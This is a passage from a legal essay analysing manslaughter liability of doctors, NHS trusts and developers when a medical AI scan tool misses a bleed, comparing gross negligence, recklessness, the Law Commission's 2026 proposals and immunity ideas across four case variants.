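The judge fined the trust £565,000 and ordered it to pay £200,000 in costs. The starting point for the fine was £850,000, which the judge reduced by a third because of the trust's poor finances. The trust had run a deficit of £23 million the year before, and a larger fine might have affected patients.

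Public hospitals are generally hard to punish with fines, because a large fine takes money from patient care and a small one may not change how the hospital is run. Bennett and Alghrani propose that courts first consider ordering a trust to fix the problem, with protected funding, deadlines and an independent monitor. For an AI tool, such an order could require regular audits of cleared scans, which would probably protect future patients better than a fine.

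They would also extend the definition of senior management to people who control safety-critical systems, including staffing, incident management and the control of clinical risk. The wording does not mention AI, but it could cover the person in charge of a trust's diagnostic software. The change would make it easier to connect a death to senior management, but the prosecution would still have to prove causation and a gross breach.

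The table applies the existing law to four ways in which an invented trust might contribute to the death in the CT case.

| What happened | Corporate manslaughter | Health and safety offence by the trust |
|---|---|---|
| The board ended radiologists' review of cleared scans to save money, despite warnings that patients would die | Possibly guilty | Probably guilty |
| A head of department changed the tool's setting without telling the board | Probably not guilty, unless senior managers had failed to control such changes | Possibly guilty |
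| A clerk forgot to send doctors the notice about the tool's flaw | Not guilty | Possibly guilty, if the trust had no reliable system for safety notices |
| The trust tested and monitored the tool properly, but it missed a bleed | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |

The first row could make the organisation guilty in Variant 1, where otherwise nobody would be to blame. The emergency doctor could not have seen the faint blood, but a radiologist might have. If the board had knowingly removed the radiologist's check, the trust could not use the doctor's innocence as a defence. In Variant 3, a trust that had left the emergency department badly understaffed might share the blame for the doctor's decision. The trust would be less to blame in Variant 4, where its tool had given the right answer.

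### Developers

The company that made the tool is a more remote target for liability. The Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 judgment in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, available on Justia, shows how a developer can avoid one kind of claim while still facing another. The case was civil, and the software, which applied fixed screening rules, was simpler than a modern AI system.

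In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old whose father had recently died of an inherited heart defect, went to a clinic for heart screening. The clinic's staff ran tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software labelled each result normal or abnormal. The report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. According to one of the clinic's doctors, nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images. Sampson's mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died in October of an inherited heart condition that the clinic had not detected.

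His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, an article about the American Medical Association's call for legal protection, Bettelheim (2026) writes that the developer was not held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The licence did matter, but the judgment is less favourable to developers than this suggests.

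The court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise for several reasons. Under the licence, the clinic was responsible for diagnosis and treatment, and most of the widow's allegations were about those. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate rules in its software, but she neither alleged nor had evidence that it had done either badly. She also had not alleged in her complaint that the program was badly designed. Her cardiology expert said that the program was meant for people in their fifties, and he blamed the clinic, not HeartWise, for using it on a man of 29.

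The court also revived the widow's claim that HeartWise had committed fraud in its advertising, because a jury could find from the evidence that Sampson had relied on the company's website when he chose the clinic. It also revived the negligence claim against the clinic and its doctors, because they had never asked the trial judge to dismiss it.

So a licence that leaves decisions to doctors may protect a developer from claims about how the doctors treated a patient, but it does not clearly protect a developer whose software is inaccurate or whose advertising is false. If the maker of the CT tool had sold it as a replacement for a radiologist while its licence required doctors to check every scan, a court might give more weight to the sales material.

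An English criminal case against a developer would be harder to win than a civil claim, but it is possible in principle. The 2007 statute covers duties connected with supplying goods and applies to companies wherever they are incorporated. The prosecution would have its best chance if senior managers knew that the tool often missed a deadly kind of bleed and hid this from hospitals. The company might argue that the doctor's decision to send the man home broke the chain of causation. That argument would be weak in Variant 1, where the company withheld information she needed, but stronger in Variant 3, where she knew about the flaw.

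Company size would matter too. In a start-up with 20 employees, the founder may decide personally whether to release a product with a known flaw, so the senior-management test is easy to meet. In a company with thousands of employees, the same decision might be made several levels below anyone who counts as senior management. A small developer could therefore be convicted for a decision that would not make a large one liable, even if the large one had sold the same flawed tool to many more hospitals.

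## Which test should apply

Making hospitals or developers easier to prosecute would not settle how much fault the law should require to convict a doctor. Some scholars want subjective recklessness to replace gross negligence, and they now have new arguments based on medical AI. Others would keep gross negligence or protect people who use approved tools as intended.

### Bartlett's argument for recklessness

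Bartlett argues that AI is a compelling reason to re-examine gross negligence as the basis for convicting healthcare workers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Automation bias makes it hard for clinicians to check a system's advice properly.
2. Nobody can explain why the system gave a particular output.
3. A clinician who disagrees with the system faces a dilemma about what to believe.
4. Many people and technologies contribute to an AI system, and they can introduce errors that nobody can detect. Whether a clinician encounters one is a matter of luck.
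5. The law treats the system's output as mere advice. This is a fiction, and it may leave her unjustly exposed when the system fails.
6. Therefore, the law should convict her only if she was subjectively reckless.

The conclusion could be wrong even if all five premises are true. Some of the premises may show only that doctors deserve leniency, which the gross negligence test already gives them.

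According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, hospitals can reduce automation bias but cannot reliably remove it. The law therefore cannot fairly expect doctors to be free of it. But a doctor who looks at a scan and misses faint blood because the tool reported none is not grossly negligent anyway, so the bias supports a recklessness test only if jurors will not make allowances for it. The mock jurors in Bernstein's experiment were only slightly more lenient toward a radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed, but much more lenient once they knew the AI's error rate. Better evidence at trial might therefore solve much of this problem without a new test.

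The lack of explanations is a weaker reason, because in experiments explanations did little to help doctors catch wrong answers. The premise is stronger where a system recommends a treatment that nobody can test in advance. Even then, a doctor who follows a sensible-looking recommendation is unlikely to be grossly negligent.

The dilemma over disagreement is a common worry, and *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper, raises it for surgeons too. Gross negligence leaves a lot of room for honest disagreement, but a recklessness test might leave less. Suppose a doctor thinks her patient is well, but the tool reports a bleed. Unless she is certain that the tool is wrong, the report makes her aware of a danger. If she then sends the patient home, her defence depends entirely on whether the risk was reasonable to take. So this premise may count against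 Bartlett's conclusion.

His point about advice is probably the best of the five. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* imagines a junior doctor in a busy emergency department where the guideline is to use an AI system for patients with chest pain. If she has only a few minutes for each patient, and good reason to think the system is better at this than she is, she will probably do what it recommends, so calling its output "advice" misdescribes her job. But this is a reason to judge her by how much control she had, which is a different question from what she was aware of. A doctor who knows that she approves reports without checking them is aware of the risk, so a recklessness test might not protect her.

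Bartlett also says that recklessness falls within the historic range of the offence and would make the law clearer. The historical claim is only partly right, since judges in manslaughter cases have often used the word "reckless" without requiring awareness of the risk. A recklessness test would make the law clearer by sparing jurors the circular question of whether conduct deserves punishment. Griffiths and Sanders reply that jurors would instead have to guess whether the defendant had noticed something that looks obvious in hindsight.

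### Moral luck

Bartlett's remaining premise, about hidden errors, concerns moral luck. It seems unfair to judge people for things outside their control, yet we blame a careless driver who kills a child much more than one who gets home safely. The philosopher Thomas Nagel distinguished luck in how our actions turn out from luck in the circumstances we face.

Liability for medical manslaughter depends heavily on luck. On the earlier figures, one in 33 patients would die if doctors acted as the doctor did in Variant 2, so for each doctor who might face a charge, about 32 others would make the same mistake without killing anyone. Griffiths and Sanders describe the case of Jamie Merrett, a paralysed man who needed a ventilator to breathe. A nurse with no training in ventilators switched it off, then made mistakes when trying to resuscitate him. Paramedics revived him after 21 minutes, but he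 had severe brain damage. Because he lived, neither the nurse, nor the agency that sent her, nor the NHS trust was criminally liable.

Hidden errors add luck in the circumstances a professional faces. Two equally careful doctors might work at different hospitals, one of which uses a tool with an undiscovered flaw. Only the doctor at that hospital risks wrongly sending a patient home because of the flaw. Bartlett is right that AI could make this kind of bad luck more common, but the gross negligence test already protects that doctor, because a risk that nobody could have discovered is neither obvious nor reasonably foreseeable.

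Under a recklessness test, a doctor's liability for manslaughter would still depend on luck. If 90 doctors knowingly took the risk in Variant 3, about one patient would die, and only that patient's doctor could be guilty of manslaughter. To remove this element of luck, Griffiths and Sanders propose an offence of "medical neglect endangering life". It would apply to a health professional, or to a hospital with a dangerous system, whose gross negligence or recklessness endangered a patient's life, whether or not the patient died. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove causation, which defeated many of the cases in their study.

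The proposal is logical, but it would treat doctors equally by making more of them criminals. All 33 doctors in the Variant 2 example could face prosecution, whereas only one could under the present law. Griffiths and Sanders want a published prosecution policy to confine the offence to serious cases, so doctors would again depend on prosecutors' discretion. One could also accept some luck in outcomes, because a death is a real difference even if it is not evidence of greater carelessness. The law already does this when it punishes causing death by dangerous driving more severely than dangerous driving.

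### Earlier critics of gross negligence

Lawyers were arguing about the threshold for medical manslaughter well before hospitals used modern AI. Oliver Quick, a legal scholar, proposed replacing the gross negligence offence with reckless manslaughter because prosecutors, judges and juries struggle with the word "gross". According to Griffiths and Sanders, his test would be largely but not wholly subjective. He would also allow a conviction where a doctor knows that a procedure carries certain risks and fails, without justification, to investigate them. Under that test, a doctor who knew that her AI tool had weaknesses and never bothered to find out what they were might still be guilty.

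Alan Merry, an anaesthetist, and Alexander McCall Smith, a law professor, distinguish errors from violations. An error, such as picking up the wrong syringe, is not a choice, so they do not regard it as morally culpable. A violation is a deliberate departure from safe practice. In Variant 4 the doctor made an error, and in Variant 3 she probably committed a violation. Variant 2 is harder to classify because the doctor chose not to open the scan but may not have thought this was dangerous. So the distinction does not resolve Variant 2, where the gross negligence and recklessness tests differ most.

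Merry also doubts that the threat of prosecution can prevent errors, since people do not decide to make them. Repeated errors with the drug vincristine support his view. Despite the publicity over Prentice and Sullman, who had injected it into a patient's spine, the same mistake killed 18-year-old Wayne Jowett in 2001, reportedly the 36th such incident worldwide.

Griffiths and Sanders reply that people can learn to be more careful, or there would be no point in telling children to be. They give the example of two patients who died after receiving a cancer drug that was far too concentrated. The nurses had not followed a warning on the containers to check the dose. A professional who heeds such warnings can prevent this kind of mistake, although it is unclear whether she needs the threat of prison as well as her conscience and her regulator. Griffiths and Sanders admit there is little evidence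 that manslaughter prosecutions have made patients safer.

They also question how much a recklessness test would change, since prosecutors already tended to charge only doctors who seemed reckless. Only about 6% of the cases they studied were typical momentary slips, and none of those led to a prosecution. This is reassuring about how prosecutors behaved between 2004 and 2009, but it is a weak argument for the present law. If prosecutors already look for recklessness, doctors might reasonably want a statute that requires it.

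### Whether carelessness deserves punishment

The most basic objection to gross negligence is that nobody should go to prison for failing to notice something. Larry Alexander, Kimberly Ferzan and Stephen Morse argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that negligence is not a culpable state of mind. On this view, if the doctor never thought of a bleed, she had no reason at that moment to act differently, so it makes no sense to blame her for not doing so.

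One answer is Hart's test of normal capacity and fair opportunity. An emergency doctor who reads "sudden, severe headache" has both, unless she is exhausted or overwhelmed. This seems right for Variant 2, but it means a court must take her working conditions seriously, since they determine whether her opportunity was fair.

Other writers look for fault before the moment of the mistake. Jeremy Horder argues that someone who deliberately does something risky makes her own luck, because she decides how to guard against the risk. Christopher Clarkson applies similar reasoning to a doctor who chooses to treat patients when she is too tired to do so safely. A doctor who has fallen into the habit of not opening scans that the tool has cleared may not think of danger on the night a patient dies, but she had many earlier chances to notice that she was no longer checking. This argument is much weaker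 if she skipped only one scan.

A pure awareness test would also treat very different people alike. Two doctors might miss the warning signs in Variant 2 for different reasons. One has worked eleven hours without a break and misreads the notes. The other rarely reads notes because she finds them tedious and does not much care what they contain. Neither thinks of a bleed, so neither is reckless. Under a gross negligence test, a jury can acquit the tired doctor and convict the indifferent one. Victor Tadros, who criticises the offence, makes a related distinction between lack of care and lack of ability, and objects that gross negligence punishes both. Griffiths and Sanders answer that they know of no modern case in which it punished mere lack of ability.

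Another objection to an awareness test is that it unfairly leaves conscientious doctors, who read notices about a tool's flaws, worse off than careless colleagues who don't. The test also gives doctors an incentive to ignore the notices, but this is a weaker objection. Probably few would ignore them for this reason, since they could still face a civil claim or action by their regulator.

Griffiths and Sanders describe a test, proposed by Margaret Brazier and Amel Alghrani, that takes account of both awareness and carelessness. A doctor who was indifferent to an obvious risk of serious injury would be grossly negligent whatever the circumstances. If she knew of the risk and took it for no accepted medical benefit, only overwhelming evidence of mitigating factors could excuse her. If she should have known of the risk and fell significantly below professional standards, ordinary evidence of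 such factors would be enough. This test would give jurors more guidance than the word "gross", but it would also make some convictions easier, because the risk need only be of serious injury and falling "significantly" below the standard is much less serious than conduct that is truly exceptionally bad.

### The Law Commission's 2026 proposals

In December 2024, the Government asked the Law Commission to review the law of homicide. Rozenberg points out in *Murder, she wrote* that Parliament has never defined murder or manslaughter by statute. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026), a summary of its consultation paper, proposes three tiers. Killing with intent to kill would be first-degree murder, and killing with intent to cause serious injury second-degree murder. The third tier, manslaughter, would cover killing by gross negligence, by recklessness, or by a dangerous crime in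 which the offender at least foresaw some injury. All three forms of manslaughter would carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

The Law Commission would keep gross negligence manslaughter for people who breach a duty of care and show "culpable inadvertence to the risk of death". Many of those it consulted were satisfied with how the offence works, so it would leave the first five elements from *Broughton* unchanged. Under the sixth, jurors now consider whether the conduct required criminal punishment, wording the Commission calls confusing and circular. They would instead decide whether the conduct was "truly exceptionally bad" and fell far below what they could reasonably expect of the defendant in the circumstances.

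Reckless manslaughter would become a clearly separate category. The Law Commission proposes that the prosecution should have to prove three things:

1. The defendant's conduct caused the death.
2. She was aware of a risk that it would cause death or serious injury.
3. It was unreasonable to take that risk in the circumstances as she knew or believed them to be.

Critics such as Bartlett and Quick want recklessness to replace gross negligence. The Commission would use both tests, so a doctor could be guilty under either one.

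The new wording on gross negligence would probably not change the verdict in any of the four variants. It removes the worst of the circularity and brings English law closer to the departure tests in Canada and New Zealand, but the threshold is as high as before. The doctor in Variant 2 might still benefit from a clearer question, since jurors angry about the death could not convict her merely because they felt somebody ought to be punished. The words "in the circumstances" would also allow her lawyers to point to a hospital that had encouraged staff to trust the tool.

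The doctor in Variant 3 would be worse off, because she could no longer argue that a 1% risk was not serious and obvious, or that her conduct was not exceptionally bad. The relevant risk would also be larger, because a missed bleed can cause serious injury without killing. A doctor in Variant 4 who had real doubts about the calcium would face the same difficulty.

The problem could extend well beyond AI, because doctors routinely and knowingly take risks with patients' lives. A surgeon who operates when a careful colleague would have waited may be negligent only in the civil sense. But if she knew the operation could kill the patient, and it did, a prosecutor could argue that she unreasonably took a known risk of death. Read literally, the proposal could therefore turn some ordinary medical negligence into manslaughter. The requirement to judge her on the facts as she believed them would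 protect her if she was mistaken about the patient's condition, but not if she understood it and made a poor decision.

The Commission justifies the new category by saying that many people regard reckless killing as one of the most culpable kinds of killing. A definition that covers a doctor who knowingly took a 1% risk to get through a queue seems too broad to fit that justification, even if prosecutors would probably bring few such cases and jurors might be slow to call a doctor's decision unreasonable. The Model Penal Code's test, which requires a substantial risk and a gross deviation from reasonable conduct, would fit better.

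The Commission does not plan to change corporate manslaughter, though it asked whether the new wording would affect that offence. It also asked whether there should be a separate offence for people who, like Broughton, culpably fail to get medical help for someone who then dies.

The present law will govern doctors for at least the next few years. According to the Law Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026), the consultation ran from 17 June to 30 September 2026, a second paper, on defences and sentencing, is due in summer 2027, and the final report is due in 2028. The Government will then decide what to do, and it rejected the Commission's 2006 proposals on homicide offences. Any new offence would almost certainly apply only to conduct after it took effect.

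### What medical bodies want

News reports up to early December 2026 include no response to the consultation from a medical body, but earlier statements by medical bodies suggest what they might say. The Medical Protection Society has called for English law to move closer to the Scottish law of culpable homicide, and for the Director of Public Prosecutions to authorise every such prosecution of a health professional. It supports prosecution in extreme cases, where a doctor meant harm or was highly reckless. The Justice Gap quotes the society's medical director, Rob Hendry, as saying that the legal bar is "too low". It also quotes a defence lawyer, Nick Barnard, who called a significant change to the criminal law "an extreme step".

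Adopting the Scottish fault test may protect professionals less than its supporters hope, because Scotland's low number of prosecutions may be due more to the Lord Advocate's caution than to the test. Requiring the Director of Public Prosecutions to consent to prosecutions could bring some of that caution to England without changing the law on fault.

Medical bodies have said more about compensation than about crime in relation to AI. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink". Medical Protection welcomed the warning and agreed that professionals should not have to answer for risks they cannot realistically manage, but it was disappointed that the Commission's report made no specific recommendations on product liability. The Government has accepted all 44 of the report's recommendations, according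 to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

### Immunity for people who use a tool properly

Parliament has already given one group of users immunity. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the authorities can approve a car as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally not guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives, but she must take over when the car signals her to. A company takes on responsibility for how the car drives and can commit an offence by withholding safety information from the regulator.

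Immunity is fair to the user of a self-driving car because the authorities have accepted that nobody needs to supervise it. NICE, however, allows brain-scan software only if a professional also reviews the scan. An equivalent immunity for doctors would make sense only for a tool approved to clear scans by itself. Even then, the doctor would remain responsible for what the tool could not detect, such as a stiff neck.

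The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' group in the United States, wants something broader. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and it criticised the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November, according to Bettelheim, it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI that they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Hospitals and others that require doctors to use a product would be responsible for its harmful errors.

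The AMA's argument is about malpractice claims. In Bettelheim's account, the AMA did not ask for protection from prosecution. Extending the idea to criminal law would raise several difficulties, starting with the meaning of "as intended". The manufacturer writes the instructions and could tell doctors to review every scan even if it knows that few have time. A doctor who relied on the tool in the usual way would then have no immunity.

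Immunity would also make it legally safer to follow a tool than to overrule it. A doctor who suspected that a "no bleed" report was wrong would know that she was protected if she accepted it, which would discourage her from using her own judgment when it could save the patient. The doctor in Variant 1 is already innocent under every test, so immunity would mainly help her by shortening the investigation. Even that is uncertain, because the police would still have to find out how she had used the tool.

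### Fault judged by actual control

A more promising idea is to tell jurors to consider how much control the doctor had, as Italy plans to do in its rules on AI. They would look past the label "advisory" and ask whether she had time to open the scan, the training to read it, someone to call for help, and real freedom to disagree with the tool. Rotas, training records and the hospital's own instructions could help answer those questions.

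This would address the strongest parts of Bartlett's argument without letting indifferent doctors escape liability. The junior doctor with a few minutes for each patient would have a good defence even if she knew the tool made mistakes, but a doctor who had time to look at the scans and never did would not.

Jurors must already consider all the circumstances, so a judge could give such a direction under the existing law. It would fit naturally into the Law Commission's new wording, which would require jurors to decide what they could reasonably expect of the defendant in the circumstances. On balance, gross negligence with that wording and an explicit direction about control seems better suited to AI than a test of awareness alone. The standard is still vague and would not tell a doctor in advance exactly how many scans she must open. But it would focus jurors on what she could have done,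 which is usually easier to prove than what she was thinking.

### The four variants under each test

The table assumes the facts and figures of the CT case. Judging fault by control would not add a row, because it would affect how jurors apply the negligence tests. It would mainly help the doctor in Variant 3 if the queue left her no real chance to open the scan.

| Test | Variant 1 (no warning) | Variant 2 (unread scan) | Variant 3 (known flaw) | Variant 4 (overruling) |
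|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Not guilty: relying on the tool was reasonable | Probably guilty: she ignored clear signs and skipped an easy check | Probably guilty, unless the queue justified the risk | Possibly guilty: a careful doctor might have asked a colleague |
| Marked or major departure from reasonable care | Not guilty: she did not depart from good practice | Possibly guilty: jurors could differ over how large the departure was | Possibly guilty: much depends on how quickly she could have checked | Probably not guilty: she looked at the scan and had a clinical reason |
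| Gross negligence (present English law) | Not guilty: she did not breach her duty | Probably not guilty: a single lapse after a reassuring report | Uncertain: she knew of the flaw, but a 1% risk may not be serious and obvious | Probably not guilty: she made an error of judgment |
| Gross negligence (proposed wording) | Not guilty: she did not breach her duty | Probably not guilty: the threshold is just as high | Uncertain: the rule on serious and obvious risk stays the same | Probably not guilty: her conduct was not exceptionally bad |
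| Proposed reckless manslaughter | Not guilty: the ordinary chance of error was reasonable to accept | Guilty only if she realised the danger | Probably guilty, unless the queue justified the risk | Guilty only if she had real doubts about the calcium |
| Recklessness under the Model Penal Code | Not guilty: the risk was not substantial | Guilty only if she realised the danger and 3.1% is a substantial risk | Probably not guilty: a 1% risk may not be substantial | Probably not guilty: even with doubts, she may not have grossly deviated from reasonable conduct |
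| Immunity for use as intended, if Parliament added it | Immune: she followed the tool and had no reason to doubt it | Probably not immune: instructions would normally tell her to consider symptoms | Not immune: the notice warned against this use | Not immune: the tool gave the right answer and she rejected it |
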